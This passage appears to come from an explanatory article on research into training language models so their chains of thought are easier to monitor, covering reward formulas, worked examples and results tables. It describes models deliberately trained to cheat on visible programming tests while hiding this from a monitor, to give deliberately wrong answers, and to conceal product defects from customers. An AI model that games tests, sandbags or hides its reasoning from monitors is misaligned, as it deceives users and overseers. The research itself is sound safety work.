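| FACT | A small, deliberately harmful disturbance makes the prompt's activations less dependable |

The researchers trained Gemma models with 1 billion parameters on the hinted arithmetic, and Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on repairing faulty programs. The reward for a repair depended on passing visible tests, so a model could earn it with a table of the expected answers. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics without hints, and gave it wrong hints only during testing.

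With these methods, both the models' behaviour and the information measures showed greater use of the chain. The models mentioned shortcuts and cheating more openly, and in some settings they followed wrong hints less often. The behavioural results are better evidence because gradient masking and the CoT gradient change the same kind of quantity that the gradient measures are based on.

None of the four methods rewards the model for giving up correct answers to produce a better chain, but they do require extra computation. The two masks rule out a standard fast method for computing attention, and the extra computation they need grows with the square of the text's length. Openness is also of limited use, because a model that discloses its table of answers has still cheated, and somebody has to read the chain and act on it.

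*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) changes the reward instead. One copy of a language model reads the chain and predicts whether a target behaviour, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer, will occur. Another copy checks the answer for that behaviour. The model being trained gets 4 points when the behaviour occurs and the first copy predicted it, loses 2 whenever the prediction is wrong, and gets 0 when the first copy correctly predicts that the behaviour won't occur.

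This reward has no term for accuracy, and the paper states that nothing in the reward guarantees that the model will keep its general accuracy. The reward also favours open misconduct over good conduct. A model earns 4 points for deliberately giving a wrong answer and saying so, but none for answering correctly with an honest chain. A penalty for drifting from the original model limits this behaviour but does not remove the incentive.

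### Rewarding a chain for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid choosing a target behaviour. They reward a chain for how much it tells about the model's own output, beyond what the prompt tells already. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* chains *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for the *i*-th pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{i,i}}{(p_{i,1} + p_{i,2} + \dots + p_{i,n})/n}$$

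Here *p*ᵢ,ₖ is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th output after the prompt and the *k*-th chain, and |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The fraction compares the output's probability after its own chain with its average probability after all the chains. Suppose a model writes four chains, and the one-token output "kidney" has probability 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If "kidney" has probability 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because knowing which chain preceded the output doesn't help to predict it.

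Two additions to the training prevent obvious failures. The reward has a ceiling, so training concentrates on the least informative chains. A penalty for changing what the model outputs after a given chain discourages it from giving old words new private meanings. The model can still change which chains it writes. It may reveal the strategy it already had, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or move to a different strategy with a different chain, which they call replacement.

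They first tried the method on models whose chains they had deliberately made worse. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while hiding from a monitor that its code was wrong. The table gives percentages, and the last two rows are averages over several runs.

| Model | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
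|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward without the penalty | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward with the penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because it raises few false alarms. The version without it scores higher on Guan and colleagues' measure, at roughly 0.44 against 0.36. But about 69% of that version's solutions neither cheated nor worked, compared with 2.5% before the new training. Correct solutions became more common, but programs that failed replaced most of the cheating.

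In the preferred version, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all solutions to 17%. Most of this improvement came from the model cheating less, which would have brought the figure down to 26% even if the monitor had not improved.

In a second experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers and hide this from a monitor. Training reduced its denials from 55.6% of cases to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

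A third experiment partly repaired the damage from compression, training that rewards a model for shorter chains. A language model graded GPT-OSS-120B's chains from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the necessary reasoning and were easy to follow. On hard science questions, compression lowered the average grade from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss, raising the grade to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on AIME and on a broad set of exam questions.

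Finally, Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose chains they had not damaged, and tested how well monitors could predict from part of a chain whether the response would be unsafe. Across three benchmarks and two monitors, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe responses and the accuracy on unsafe ones) rose by 3 to 11 points. The share of unsafe responses fell on two benchmarks and rose by about one point on the third.

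### A truer chain or a more predictive one

Anwar and colleagues' formula doesn't account for truth, so a false chain that leads reliably to one output scores as high as a true one. The penalty for private codes discourages new meanings, but it doesn't correct a rationalisation that the original model could already write.

The formula also cannot detect the influence of a hint that always works. It compares chains written for the same prompt, and the doctor's line is the same for all of them. If that line makes the model answer "kidney" every time, and the output is only the answer, every chain scores zero whether or not it mentions the doctor. Completeness, as Jia and colleagues define it, compares different prompts and would at least penalise a chain that doesn't indicate which organ the model will choose.

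Monitorability can also rise because a model's answers have become more predictable in general. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* links its gains to narrower, less varied responses. The gains also often came with less attention from the answer to the chain. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but we would expect it to increase if the model had come to rely more on its chain. In the safety tests of Anwar and colleagues, a probe on the model's activations improved by 3 to 9 points, nearly as much as the monitors that read the text. That fits their view that the training makes safety information more accessible, but it would also happen if the model settled on its response earlier.

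Their programming experiment does provide some evidence about reliance. They had the models from before and after training write code from each other's chains. The trained model's chains accounted for most of the rise in correct programs, while the change in how the model wrote code after a given chain had little effect. So the chains helped to determine the code, as the definition requires.

Another measure is the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changes the probability of the model's final answer. On science questions, this share rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in the uncompressed model and from 37.4% to 41.9% in the compressed one. On ethical questions with a cue in favour of one answer, it rose from 24% to 32%, but the chains also became about twice as long, which gives more chances to find such a passage. The 95% intervals overlap in all these comparisons. In a later summary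 of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe the result as an increase in the chain's relevance to the answer. This fairly describes the direction of the changes, but the size of the effect is not yet clear.

A sharper test would apply the training and then plant hints that were new to the model. If its chains mentioned those hints more often, without citing hints that had no effect, the training would have made the chains more accurate about what caused the answers. If observers only became better at guessing the answers from the chains, the training would have made the chains more predictive.
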